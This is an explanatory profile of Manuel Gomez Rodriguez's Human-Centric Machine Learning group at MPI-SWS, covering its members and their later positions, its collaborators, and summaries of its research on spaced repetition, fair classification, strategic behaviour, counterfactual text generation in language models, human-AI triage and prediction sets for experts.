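# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez's Human-Centric Machine Learning group: its students, collaborators and influence

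## Who has worked in the group, and where are they now?

Computer scientist Manuel Gomez Rodriguez leads the Human-Centric Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. The group designs algorithms that help people decide, learn and judge. It also studies strategic behaviour, in which people or companies change what they do or report because they know the rule an algorithm will use to judge or pay them. About a dozen people appear repeatedly on the group's papers. Four of its doctoral students finished between August 2025 and September 2026, so several of the people who built its work on decisions are now elsewhere.

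A *decision support system* is software that gives a person a prediction or a shorter list of options and leaves the decision to them. A radiologist uses one when they see a model's estimate that a shadow is a tumour and then write the diagnosis. A bank's computer that refuses a loan without anyone looking at the application is not a decision support system.

*Human-AI complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a radiologist gets 80 scans in 100 right and a model gets 85. If the radiologist always follows the model, the pair gets 85, the same as the model alone. To do better, the radiologist must overrule the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right. This is possible whenever the two make mistakes on different scans, but it is hard to know which scans those are.

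A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different and the rest stayed the same, for example, "This patient, who died, would have lived on the other drug." Nobody can go back and give that patient the other drug, so such a claim always depends on assumptions about how the outcome came about. By contrast, records of many patients can support an ordinary prediction such as "Patients like this one usually do better on the other drug."

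### From social networks to human decisions

Gomez Rodriguez completed a degree in telecommunications engineering at Carlos III University in Madrid in 2006 and a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in June 2013. In an early profile, Gomez Rodriguez described the doctorate as joint between Stanford and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) in Tübingen and Stuttgart. A postdoctoral fellowship at MPI-IS followed, from July 2013 to October 2014. The CV on the MPI-SWS site lists a tenure-track post from November 2014 and a regular faculty post from March 2021. This is close to the normal schedule described in MPI-SWS's *Tenure-track Openings at Computer Science MPIs*, in which a first contract runs for six years and a permanent one can follow an evaluation in the sixth.

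The early profile is about large networks, the Web and social media, and doesn't mention decision-making. The workshops that Gomez Rodriguez helped organise show roughly when the subject changed. Up to 2015 they dealt with how things spread through networks; the one in February 2014 was called "Diffusion Networks and Cascade Analytics". He helped organise two workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2019. One covered temporal point processes, the mathematics of events scattered over time, such as posts and reshares, and the other was called "Human-Centric Machine Learning". Since then nearly all the workshops have been about people and algorithms, though one in 2021 was about pandemics.

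In September 2020 the European Research Council (ERC), a public funder of basic research across Europe, awarded Gomez Rodriguez a Starting Grant of 1.49 million euros over five years. Fewer than 14% of applicants got one that year, according to MPI-SWS's *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Starting Grant* (2020). His proposal started from the observation that human and algorithmic decisions influence each other. For example, a lender's past decisions train a model, the model's scores affect the lender's next decisions, and those become new training data, so an old bias can persist or grow. Gomez Rodriguez promised algorithms that would account for this loop, be able to work at different levels of automation, anticipate that people respond strategically, and give the people affected something they could act on. The intended applications included content moderation, credit scoring and medical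 diagnosis.

The proposal also opposed an approach common among designers, which is to treat a machine learning model as a way to replace people at some task. In *AI just needs a little of that human touch*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, Gomez Rodriguez says this approach doesn't reflect how people use such models.

A second, larger ERC award, a Consolidator Grant of about 2 million euros, came in December 2024 for a project called "Counterfact: Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines". It was due to start directly after the first grant ended in 2025. CORDIS's *Human-Centric Machine Learning* gives the end of April 2025 as the close of the first grant's third reporting period. The new project has two main uses for counterfactuals. One is to work out how a person would have decided with different advice, so that a system can anticipate how people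 will respond to its advice. The other is to identify alternatives to someone's past decisions that would have turned out better, and use them for teaching.

In the proposal, Gomez Rodriguez set an ambitious target: decision support systems that can raise the average quality of human decisions and never lower it. Because this standard applies to the average, a system could meet it and still mislead some people in some cases. He also planned large studies with both laypeople and experts, a sensible precaution because the guarantee depends on how real people behave.

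Gomez Rodriguez used each grant to advertise for doctoral students and postdocs. The emphasis has since shifted again. In June 2023 he put together a talk on "provably" improving decision support, summarizing recent work in an area with plenty left to do. The equivalent talk in June 2026 was on the economics of generative AI, including how companies charge for AI models.

### The first generation

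Abir De joined as a postdoc with a background in the group's older subject, social computing, in which De had held a Google India PhD Fellowship in 2013. De then became a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. Saarland Informatics Campus' announcement, *Abir De accepts faculty position at IIT Bombay*, gives no date, but De won a research award at IIT Bombay in 2020, so the move was probably no later than that.

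Judging by a page De kept up to late 2025, De is still an assistant professor and holds the Bhide Family Chair from 2025 to 2028. De supervises three doctoral students and works mostly on neural networks for graphs, for instance to determine whether one graph contains another, and on choosing small subsets of training data that work nearly as well as the full set. The page lists dividing decisions between people and machines as one of five interests. De continues that work in a newer project on which further facts about a case a system should ask for when it helps someone decide. Of the early members, De is the one who took the group's central subject into an academic post.

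Utkarsh Upadhyay and Behzad Tabibian went into business together. Upadhyay studied at IIT Kanpur and at EPFL in Lausanne, then did his doctoral research at MPI-SWS on how information travels through networks. He collaborated with Yahoo! Research during his doctorate and, as a software engineer, helped a Zurich teaching start-up grow from zero to more than 100,000 users, according to Falling Walls' *Utkarsh Upadyhay* [sic]. He also wrote a short account for general readers of an experiment on spaced repetition, the timing of reviews to help people remember.

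Tabibian was only loosely a member of the group. He did his doctorate at MPI-IS, where Gomez Rodriguez had been a postdoc, rather than at MPI-SWS, but he wrote papers with the group. One of them, on strategic behaviour, appeared in *Management Science* in 2024, well after his student days. Falling Walls' *Behzad Tabibian* also lists degrees from Pittsburgh and Edinburgh and jobs as a machine learning scientist at Amazon and Facebook.

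They founded Reasonal, with Tabibian as chief executive and Upadhyay as chief technology officer. Its product seems to have varied. Upadhyay's Falling Walls profile describes it as "smart Post-its for the Web". *Reasonal*, a listing on BetaList, a site where start-ups look for early users, describes an app that organises a worker's files and links across Google Drive, Dropbox, Slack and Microsoft Teams, with a waiting list for a closed trial. Neither description is dated, so it is unclear which came first.

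It is unclear whether the app ever left its trial or what either founder does today. A profile on a Springer Nature community site, *Utkarsh Upadhyay*, also lists him as co-founder and technology chief of Reasonal, but it too is undated. All of these pages could be several years old, so they are not good evidence that the company is still in business.

### Four doctorates in thirteen months

Gomez Rodriguez supervised the next four students during the years of the first ERC grant, and their subjects follow its proposal closely.

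Stratis Tsirtsis defended first, on 19 August 2025, with the highest grade. Tsirtsis worked on counterfactuals and strategic behaviour. One paper, at NeurIPS 2023, gives a method for looking back over a series of decisions, such as a course of treatment, and finding the series that would have led to the best outcome. Another, for a cognitive science conference in 2024, models how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI that have acted together. In October 2025 Gomez Rodriguez announced that Tsirtsis was moving to the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam as a postdoc. Tsirtsis has continued to collaborate with the group as co-author of two papers accepted for NeurIPS 2026, and was due to teach a tutorial at the same conference with Gomez Rodriguez and Ander Artola Velasco, a more recent co-author.

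The same announcement covered Nina Corvelo Benz, who was supervised by Gomez Rodriguez at MPI-SWS and Niko Beerenwinkel at ETH Zurich under the doctoral programme of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Corvelo Benz studied decision support with health care in mind, particularly how an AI's stated confidence should relate to the confidence of the person using it. Corvelo Benz then moved to the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry, after visiting Karsten Borgwardt's department there as a student and writing a paper with Borgwardt and three colleagues. The paper is about recommending antibiotics from mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies bacteria by the masses of their molecules. It uses conformal prediction, a method that gives a short list of answers containing the true one with a probability chosen in advance. The department's staff page, Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry's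 *People*, lists Corvelo Benz as a "Postdoctoral Researcher" alongside all four co-authors, which makes this the most firmly confirmed of the four moves.

In the first half of the thesis "Predictive Accuracy and Fairness in Human-AI Teams", Nastaran Okati argues that a model meant to work alongside a person should be trained to account for that person. The model that is most accurate on its own may not produce the best results when paired with a person, because the cases it gets right may be the ones the person would have got right anyway. The second half is about the people affected when a human and an AI together decide who gets an interview or a loan. These decisions can be biased, and over time they change which groups hold which positions.

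Okati had studied computer engineering at Ferdowsi University of Mashhad and had won a best student paper award for work on data packing. She overlapped with the group's first generation and wrote with De about how to split cases between a model and a human expert. During her doctorate she interned at Meta, working on multicalibration (checking that a model's stated probabilities are right within many overlapping groups as well as overall), and visited Amazon to research how to trace the causes of outliers in data.

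Okati is now a group leader at MPI-IS. The notice of her move on Gomez Rodriguez's page is dated 4 May 2025, but the year must be a mistake for 2026, because the notice sits between entries from 30 April and 8 May 2026. Okati's own page also lists workshop papers from the summer of 2025 while still describing her as a final-year student looking for a job.

The last was Eleni Straitouri, who had an engineering degree from the National Technical University of Athens and began with the practical question of how to build decision support that reliably improves experts' decisions. She aimed for "distribution-free" performance guarantees, which hold without assumptions about the shape of the data. Her paper with Gomez Rodriguez on prediction sets, short lists of possible answers from which the person chooses, won a best paper award at a 2023 workshop on AI and human-computer interaction. MPI-SWS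 reported that she received a Google PhD Fellowship in 2024, one of 85 worldwide. On 29 September 2026, Gomez Rodriguez announced that Straitouri had earned her doctorate and moved to IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, as tenure-track faculty.

The current positions given for Okati and Straitouri come from their adviser's announcement, since their own pages date from their student years. There is little reason to doubt it, because a supervisor of several years is well placed to know and both items are recent.

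All four stayed in research, and none joined a company that builds AI, although Okati had also been looking at industry jobs. Two went straight from the doctorate to posts where they can direct their own research, without the postdoc that commonly comes first in the field. They may well continue working on their old subjects, but both moves are too recent to tell.

### Current and recent members

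Since the departures, Ander Artola Velasco has become Gomez Rodriguez's most frequent co-author. Artola Velasco first appears on a paper in February 2025 and by autumn 2026 was co-writing nearly every new one, most of them on pricing or auditing AI models. D. Rontogiannis has written two preprints with Gomez Rodriguez and Artola Velasco, the first in February 2026 and the second in September. T. Qiu has written one with Gomez Rodriguez, also in September 2026.

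Ivi Chatzi has been writing with the group since early 2024 and led two of its studies of language models. One extends the group's interest in counterfactuals to these models. A language model chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so changing the prompt and running it again mixes the effect of the new prompt with the effect of new random choices. Chatzi and colleagues kept the randomness the same so they could see what the model would have written if only the prompt had changed. Chatzi's latest preprint with the group dates from February 2026.

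Suhas Thejaswi regularly co-authored papers through 2024, on prediction sets, ranking language models and assigning refugees to places to live. Thejaswi's last paper with the group reached a conference in January 2026, but the group first released it in February 2025, so Thejaswi looks more like a recent member than a current one. Giovanni De Toni was first author of a 2024 paper on human-AI complementarity, with Okati, Thejaswi and Straitouri, but that single paper could as easily have come from a visit as from a job. Gomez Rodriguez names these people as co-authors without giving their ranks, so the table doesn't specify their positions.

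| Name | Role in the group | Main subject there | Latest known position | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abir De | Postdoc | Sharing decisions between people and models | Assistant professor, IIT Bombay | Late 2025 |
| Utkarsh Upadhyay | Doctoral student | Spread of information; human learning | Co-founder and technology chief, Reasonal | Undated, probably old |
| Behzad Tabibian | Co-author; doctorate at MPI-IS | Human learning; strategic behaviour | Co-founder and chief executive, Reasonal | Undated, probably old |
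| Stratis Tsirtsis | Doctoral student | Counterfactuals; strategic behaviour | Postdoc, Hasso Plattner Institute | October 2025 |
| Nina Corvelo Benz | Doctoral student, jointly with ETH Zurich | AI confidence and human confidence | Postdoc, MPI of Biochemistry | October 2025, and the department's staff page |
| Nastaran Okati | Doctoral student | Accuracy and fairness in human-AI teams | Group leader, MPI-IS | May 2026 |
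| Eleni Straitouri | Doctoral student | Prediction sets for experts | Tenure-track faculty, IMDEA Software | September 2026 |
| Ander Artola Velasco | Co-author since 2025 | Pricing and auditing of AI models | Active with the group | October 2026 |
| D. Rontogiannis | Co-author since 2026 | Economics of AI models | Active with the group | September 2026 |
| Ivi Chatzi | Co-author since 2024 | Language models and counterfactuals | Probably still with the group | February 2026 |
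| Suhas Thejaswi | Co-author since 2024 | Prediction sets; ranking of language models | Unclear | January 2026 |
| Giovanni De Toni | Co-author, 2024 | Complementarity with prediction sets | Unclear | 2024 |

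## Who are the recurring collaborators, and what did they produce together?

Gomez Rodriguez's most frequent senior collaborators have been Bernhard Schölkopf, a founding director of MPI-IS, and Isabel Valera, who was at MPI-SWS in 2017. Schölkopf co-wrote at least five papers with him between 2018 and 2024, and Valera at least four between 2017 and 2020. Krishna Gummadi and Adish Singla, both of MPI-SWS, have each co-written at least two with him. Tobias Gerstenberg, a psychologist at Stanford, has worked with him on one research paper and one tutorial.

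Two others had smaller roles. Niloy Ganguly of IIT Kharagpur co-wrote a 2020 paper with De and Gomez Rodriguez on dividing predictions between a model and people. Nuria Oliver helped organise the 2019 workshop on human-centric machine learning.

### Spaced repetition with Bernhard Schölkopf

People remember more when they spread their reviews out than when they cram. Learning apps have long relied on the same fixed rules for every learner, such as showing a word again after 2 days, then 4, then 8. In *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, Tabibian, Upadhyay, De, Ali Zarezade and colleagues (2019) instead calculated a schedule from how quickly each learner forgets each item. Schölkopf and Gomez Rodriguez jointly supervised Tabibian's doctorate, according to Innovations Report's *Helping to memorize information more efficiently using Artificial Intelligence*.

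In the model, the chance of recalling an item is e^(−nt), where t is the time since the last review and n is the forgetting rate. The rate falls by a fixed proportion when the learner gets the item right and rises by a different fixed proportion when they get it wrong. For example, a learner who forgets a word at a rate of 0.1 a day would have about a 90% chance of recalling it after one day and a 50% chance after seven. If a correct answer then halved the rate, the chance would take fourteen days to fall to 50% again.

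Reviews help memory but take time, so Tabibian and colleagues put a penalty on forgetting and another on frequent reviews. They then looked for the schedule with the lowest total penalty, using optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system at the least cost. The answer is surprisingly simple:

review rate = (1 − m) / √q

Here m is the current chance of recall, so 1 − m is the chance that the learner has forgotten, and q sets how heavily reviews are penalized. The review rate is zero just after a review and rises as the memory fades. With q at 4, the invented learner's review rate reaches once every four days when their chance of recall has dropped to 50%. An algorithm called MEMORIZE picks the review times at random to match the rate.

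The schedule is optimal only if the memory model is right. Laboratory studies suggest that reviewing something still fresh does little for long-term memory, but the model counts every correct answer equally. This may not matter much in practice, because the formula makes such early reviews rare.

To test the schedule, the researchers used two weeks of records from Duolingo, a language-learning app, covering about 12 million study sessions. They couldn't change anyone's schedule, but users often ignored the recommended review times. Some followed a pattern close to MEMORIZE. Others came closer to a constant rate of review, or to reviewing each word just as they were about to forget it. The researchers took the quarter of cases closest to each pattern, matched them by number of reviews and length of study, and treated the last review as a memory test. Cases close to MEMORIZE generally showed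 slower forgetting.

They also compared each of 322 heavy users with themselves, and found that these users tended to forget less when their timing was closer to MEMORIZE. This comparison is more convincing because it can't be explained by better students having better habits. Still, neither comparison shows what would happen if an app imposed the schedule.

Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues (2021) ran that kind of experiment, without Schölkopf, in *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more*. It involved about 50,700 people in Germany who used an app to study for the written driving test between December 2019 and July 2020. Learners decided when to open the app, so the new algorithm, SELECT, chose only which questions to show. It used the same formula, so the more likely a learner was to have forgotten an answer, the more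 likely the question was to appear. One comparison group got questions at random and another got the easiest questions first.

SELECT lowered the forgetting rate by a median of about 48% compared with random questions and 40% compared with easiest-first. The headline result was that learners remembered the material about 69% longer. *Machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more effectively*, a summary for general readers, reports that figure relative to easiest-first. The main text of the article gives 40% instead of 69%, probably by mistake, since a 40% lower forgetting rate means remembering for about 67% longer.

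Upadhyay and colleagues based these figures on 11,481 of the 50,700 learners, leaving out anyone who used the app for less than two days or changed groups by reinstalling it. People in the SELECT group were also more likely to quit in the first two days. If those who quit were mostly less committed, those who stayed would have done better whatever the algorithm did, so the true effect may be smaller than 69%. The trial also didn't compare SELECT with a strong competitor, such as the hand-tuned schedules that apps already use. It is still much better evidence than the Duolingo records, because learners were randomly assigned to the algorithms.

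### Fair classification with Krishna Gummadi and Isabel Valera

In 2017 Gummadi, Valera and Gomez Rodriguez published two papers with Muhammad Bilal Zafar, also of MPI-SWS, on preventing unfairness in classifiers, models that sort people into categories such as "will repay" and "won't repay". Discrimination law already recognised two kinds of unfairness. Disparate treatment means treating otherwise similar people differently because of, say, their sex. Disparate impact means decisions favour one group more often than another, whatever the reason.

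*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) added *disparate mistreatment*, in which a model makes mistakes at different rates for different groups. For example, a lender's decisions show disparate mistreatment if it refuses 20% of the women who would have repaid and 10% of the men who would have repaid, even if it approves the same share of women and men overall. Measuring it requires records of what the right decisions would have been.

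Which mistakes matter depends on the decision. A court deciding whom to hold before trial may worry most about false positives, people the model wrongly marks as dangerous. A lender may instead worry about false negatives, good borrowers it turns away.

Requiring equal error rates when training a model makes the best model very hard to find, because an error rate jumps each time someone crosses the line between yes and no. Zafar and colleagues used a smoother substitute. They scored each misclassified person by how far they fell on the wrong side of the line, and gave everyone else zero. They then required the covariance between this score and group membership, a measure of how much the two vary together, to stay within a small limit. The closer the limit is to zero, the more evenly the mistakes should fall on the two groups.

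The model needs data on people's groups only during training, so it can also avoid disparate treatment. A method that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published at about the same time sets a different cut-off for each group, so it needs the person's group for every decision.

The main test used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on 5,278 black and white offenders in Broward County, Florida. An ordinary model predicted who would reoffend within two years with 66.8% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 35% of the black offenders who did not reoffend, compared with 17% of the white ones, and missed 31% of black reoffenders, compared with 61% of white ones. Applying the fairness constraint to both kinds of error cut the first gap from 18 percentage points to 3 and the second from 30 to 11, while accuracy fell only to 66.1%. Hardt's method cut both gaps to about 1 point,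 with 64.5% accuracy. Every method in this test used race as an input, so the test doesn't show how well the constraint works without it.

The constraint can also widen other gaps between groups. In artificial data where one group was harder to classify, limiting only the gap in false negatives widened the gap in false positives from 25 points to 55. Limiting both gaps reduced accuracy from 80% to 69%. Users of the method therefore have to decide first which mistakes do the most harm.

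Gummadi and Gomez Rodriguez also taught a course together, *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, at Saarland University from October 2018 to February 2019. The first half covered fairness and making models understandable, and the second covered predicting and improving human decisions. De and Upadhyay were among the teaching assistants. Valera and Gomez Rodriguez kept writing together, with Singla in 2018 on making human decisions more accurate and fair, and with Schölkopf in 2020 on fair decisions from imperfect predictions.

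### Strategic behaviour with Adish Singla and Schölkopf

When a bank publishes its rule for granting loans, applicants can adapt to it. In *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2019) worked out what rule a decision maker should publish, knowing that people will respond. Their co-authors included Singla, Schölkopf and Moein Khajehnejad, who was then an intern at MPI-SWS. *Management Science* published the paper in 2024.

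Tsirtsis and colleagues pointed out that this kind of response can be real improvement. A driver who slows down to get cheaper insurance, for instance, may become a safer driver. Much of the earlier research had treated such responses as cheating that a model had to withstand.

They treated the problem as a game in which the decision maker moves first, by publishing the chance of acceptance for each type of applicant. Applicants then choose whether and how to change, weighing a better chance against the effort required. A decision maker who knows how much effort each change takes can predict the responses and set the chances accordingly.

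Suppose a lender breaks even on applicants who are 60% likely to repay. Ana is 90% likely to repay, but Ben is only 70% likely because he has credit card debt. If the lender assumes applicants won't change, it lends to both. But if Ben would clear his debt to get the loan, and doing so would make him as reliable as Ana, the lender should announce that it lends only to people without card debt. Ben then pays off his debt, and both get loans and are 90% likely to repay. If clearing the debt would cost Ben more than the loan is worth to him, however, he'll keep the debt, and the lender will lose a profitable customer.

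The best rule can involve a lottery. In one of the paper's examples, strong applicants always repay, middling ones repay 70% of the time and weak ones 40%. The best rule accepts every strong applicant, a random 70% of middling ones and no weak ones. A 70% chance of acceptance is enough to make weak applicants improve to middling, while middling applicants still have a reason to become strong. The expected profit is 0.66 per applicant, where 1 is the value of a repaid loan, compared with 0.63 for the best fixed cut-off and 0.48 for accepting everyone. A bank might struggle to defend a lottery between identical applicants, and the researchers left fairness for future work.

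Finding the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. The proof shows that a fast method would also quickly solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions.

The researchers therefore offered two shortcuts. The first works when larger improvements always cost more and the costs of successive steps add up. It builds the rule from smaller pieces, and in small tests the result closely matched the best possible rule, though this is not guaranteed. The second works for any costs. It adjusts the rule for one type of applicant at a time until no single change helps, so it can miss a better rule that requires several changes at once.

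They tried this second method on a bank's credit card records. They assumed that a change is harder the further it moves someone up the ranking on a measure such as their latest bill, and that nobody can erase a history of late payments. The resulting rule was more profitable than the best fixed cut-off or one that ignored how applicants would respond, and profits were higher when changes were easier to make.

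The researchers used real records but simulated the applicants' responses. They assumed that all applicants know the rule, calculate perfectly and become as reliable as the people they now resemble. The last assumption is the most doubtful, and a lender using this rule could lose money if applicants can make themselves look reliable without becoming so.

### Counterfactuals in people, with Tobias Gerstenberg

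Gerstenberg studies how people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone differently. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) applies this idea to how people assign blame when a person and an AI fail together. In the study, 50 people watched 16 animations of a car that reaches a workplace too late. The human in the car knows about road closures, the AI knows about traffic, and partway through the trip the human decides which of them will drive the rest of the way.

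Each pair of animations showed the same journey and the same choices, and differed only in whether the car would have arrived on time if the human had chosen differently. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that this difference affected how much people blamed the human. Blame for the AI depended more simply on how much it had actually contributed to the failure. This is early evidence from a small group watching animations, and people may well judge real accidents differently.

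The three also prepared a tutorial, "Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines", which Tsirtsis presented at a conference in July 2025. It shared its name with a workshop held in Hawaii two years earlier, ICML's *Could it have been different?* (2023). One aim of the workshop was to find out what machine learning could take from cognitive science, according to van der Schaar Lab's *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines Workshop@ICML'23* (2023). The organisers listed on ICML's page include Gomez Rodriguez, Tsirtsis, Corvelo Benz and Valera. Gerstenberg isn't listed, but his co-author Sarah A. Wu is.

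### Counterfactuals in language models

The group studied counterfactuals in language models without Gerstenberg or the other senior collaborators. At each step, a language model gives every possible token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a sampler randomly picks one according to those probabilities. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) kept the randomness in this sampling fixed while changing one token in a model's answer. They could change "blue" to "purple" in an answer about favourite colours, for example, and see how the model would have continued.

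Their sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, it picks each token exactly as often as the token's probability requires. The sampler saves the state of the random number generator at each step so it can reuse the same numbers after someone edits a token. At each later step, it then picks the original token again unless the edit has made some other token more likely relative to it.

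In one test, Chatzi and colleagues changed a ship captain's name in a story from Lyra to Maeve and regenerated the text that followed with the same random numbers. The next sentence stayed the same, but the ending changed from Lyra losing everyone she loves to Maeve finding her lost love again. Because the random numbers were the same, the new name must have caused the change. Across 2,000 questions, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than rerunning with new ones did.

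The method can also reveal biases that averages hide. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, made up 114 people for a mock census, and the median income was the same for men and women. When the researchers changed men to women and regenerated the rest, most incomes stayed the same or fell. When they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose. The sample is small, and the result may depend on the sampler, because another sampler could give each token the same probability as this one does and still produce a different answer about what would have happened.

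*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to compare models. Its co-authors included Thejaswi, now at Aalto University in Finland. Two identical models can get different scores on a test because they choose words partly at random. Giving both the same random numbers doesn't change the average difference between their scores, but it reduces the variance of that difference by twice the covariance of the scores. The reduction is therefore largest when the models tend to get the same questions right.

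Comparing two Llama models of different sizes on college computer science questions took 40% fewer samples for the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but there was almost none for very different ones.

Sharing random numbers between models can also change their ranking when a judge picks the better of two answers. If one model gives the better of two possible answers 50% of the time and another does so 40% of the time, then with separate random numbers the stronger model wins 30% of comparisons and the weaker one wins 20%. With shared numbers, the stronger model wins 10% and the weaker one never wins. The gap is 10 points either way, but with three or more models, the ranking by average win rate can change.

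In a test with 500 chat questions and GPT-4o as the judge, a Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place when the models used separate random numbers, but the full model came first alone when they shared the same ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that some models' apparent advantages in existing rankings may come from randomness. Sharing random numbers makes sense for a developer choosing between two versions of a model. Ordinary users, however, get answers generated with separate random numbers, so the usual win rates may be closer to what they experience.

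The method also requires access to each model's token probabilities, and so far it works only for models that use the same set of tokens. So for now it is most useful to companies testing new versions of their own models.

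## What did each student add to the work on decision support?

Abir De began the group's work on decision support with *algorithmic triage*, which assigns each case to either a model or a human expert. A model might judge most posts on a website, while moderators judge the rest. Nastaran Okati extended triage to neural networks. Eleni Straitouri then worked on systems that help a person with every case. Nina Corvelo Benz studied how an AI should present its confidence.

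### Dividing cases between people and models

Triage has a chicken-and-egg problem, which De and colleagues pointed out in 2020. The best model depends on which cases it will get, but the best way to divide the cases depends on the model. De's first two papers tackled this for two simple kinds of model, ridge regression and support vector machines. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, covered any model that engineers can train by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment used for neural networks. They set out to minimise

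average loss = E[(1 − π) × model loss + π × human loss]

E means the average over all cases, and loss measures how bad a mistake is. For each case, π is 1 if a person decides and 0 if the model does. Experts' time is limited, so people can decide at most a share b of the cases.

For any given model, the best rule gives people the cases where the model's expected loss exceeds theirs by the most, because handing over a case lowers the total expected loss by that difference. It stops when the budget runs out or the difference falls to zero. Suppose a moderator has time for one of two posts. The model has a 50% chance of misjudging the first, and the moderator has a 45% chance. For the second, the model's chance is 30% and the moderator's is 5%. The moderator should take the second post, even though the model is more likely to misjudge the first.

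Okati and colleagues showed that a model trained to work alone can be the wrong one for a team, a point Okati later argued in the thesis. They used 72 artificial data points that followed two different curves, and a model that could fit only one curve at a time. When the model was trained to work alone, its fit was a compromise between the two curves, with an average loss of 0.0053. Sending the right points to simulated experts cut the loss to 0.0020. A model trained for the team fitted some regions closely and others poorly, but the experts handled the poorly fitted regions and the loss fell to 0.0009. When the researchers paired this second model with the triage rule meant for the first, the loss rose to 0.0031.

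The model and the rule must therefore be trained together. The algorithm alternates between picking the cases where people have the largest advantage over the model and training the model on the rest. In real use, nobody knows in advance whether a person or the model will be right, so a second model is trained to predict which cases should go to people.

This method, at its best setting, made fewer errors than four alternatives did at theirs when tested on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and 10,000 labelled pictures of galaxies. The best results came with a budget of up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies. However, the researchers treated the most common human label as the truth, which makes the humans look more accurate. They also took the human decisions from old labels instead of having people use the system live, so the test can't show whether moderators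 would stay as accurate if they saw only the posts a model had passed on.

### Short lists instead of single answers

Triage gives people no help with the cases they receive. In a more common design, a model suggests an answer and the expert has to judge when to overrule it. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), Straitouri, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the need for this judgment. Their system shows the expert a prediction set, a short list of possible answers, and requires them to choose from it.

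The lists come from conformal prediction. To build lists that contain the true answer 95% of the time, a designer could do the following:

1. Take 99 past cases with known answers that the classifier didn't see in training.
2. For each case, subtract the classifier's score for the true answer from 1. The result is near 0 if the classifier favoured the truth and near 1 if it was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest, and use the 95th as the cut-off.
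4. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.8, an answer needs a score of at least 0.2 to make the list. If the classifier scores a rash as 0.55 for eczema, 0.30 for psoriasis and 0.15 for ringworm, the doctor chooses between eczema and psoriasis.

This works because a new case from the same source as the 99 old ones is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the first 95. More generally, with m past cases and a chosen error rate α,

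1 − α ≤ P(truth is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1)

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though the lists will be longer. It holds only on average across patients, so the lists could include the correct diagnosis 99% of the time for common diseases and much less often for rare ones. The guarantee can also fail altogether if new patients differ from the old ones.

A list that nearly always contains the truth isn't necessarily the most useful one. An expert who must choose from the list is right only if the truth is on it and they then pick it, so

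accuracy = P(truth is in the set) × P(expert picks it, if it is there)

Suppose the lists contain the correct answer 95% of the time, and the expert picks it 85% of the time when it is there. Overall accuracy is about 81%. Longer lists might contain the correct answer 99% of the time, but with more wrong options to choose from, the expert might pick it only 78% of the time, which lowers accuracy to 77%. Very short lists might contain it only 80% of the time, with the expert picking it 95% of the time when it is there, for an accuracy of 76%.

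Straitouri and colleagues therefore looked for the error rate that helps the expert most. With m past cases there are only m different cut-offs, so a computer can try them all. Predicting what the expert would do with each list is harder. They started from how often the expert, working alone, confuses each answer with each of the others, and assumed that removing an option doesn't change the relative appeal of the rest. If an expert picks the truth 60% of the time and two wrong answers 20% each, removing one wrong answer raises the chance of picking the truth to 60/80, or 75%.

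The guarantee above doesn't apply when α is chosen this way, because it assumes that nobody used the calibration cases to choose α. The researchers relied instead on a version that allows a small margin of error and needs enough calibration cases. In their simulations, the system cut the simulated experts' errors by about 80%. But these experts followed the same kind of rule that the researchers had used to design the system, so it still had to be tested with real people.

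### Must people stick to the list?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) ran a much larger study in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collecting 194,407 answers from 2,751 people recruited online. The participants sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, clock and boat. In the strict version, they had to choose from the system's list of categories. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and give an answer that wasn't on the list. Between them, the participants saw every list the system could produce for every picture.

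The classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. People did better with the strict version than with the lenient one across the whole range of competitive settings, even though the lenient version lets them choose an answer outside the list when the right one is missing. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that, with the lenient version, people got fewer pictures right when the right answer was missing from the list than they got wrong when it was there.

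In the same study, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also proposed a way to find the best setting without a model of the expert. They assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. Each answer then reveals what would have happened under many other settings. Their algorithm always tests the middle setting of those still in doubt, so it can learn something about all 120 possible settings from about seven answers instead of 120.

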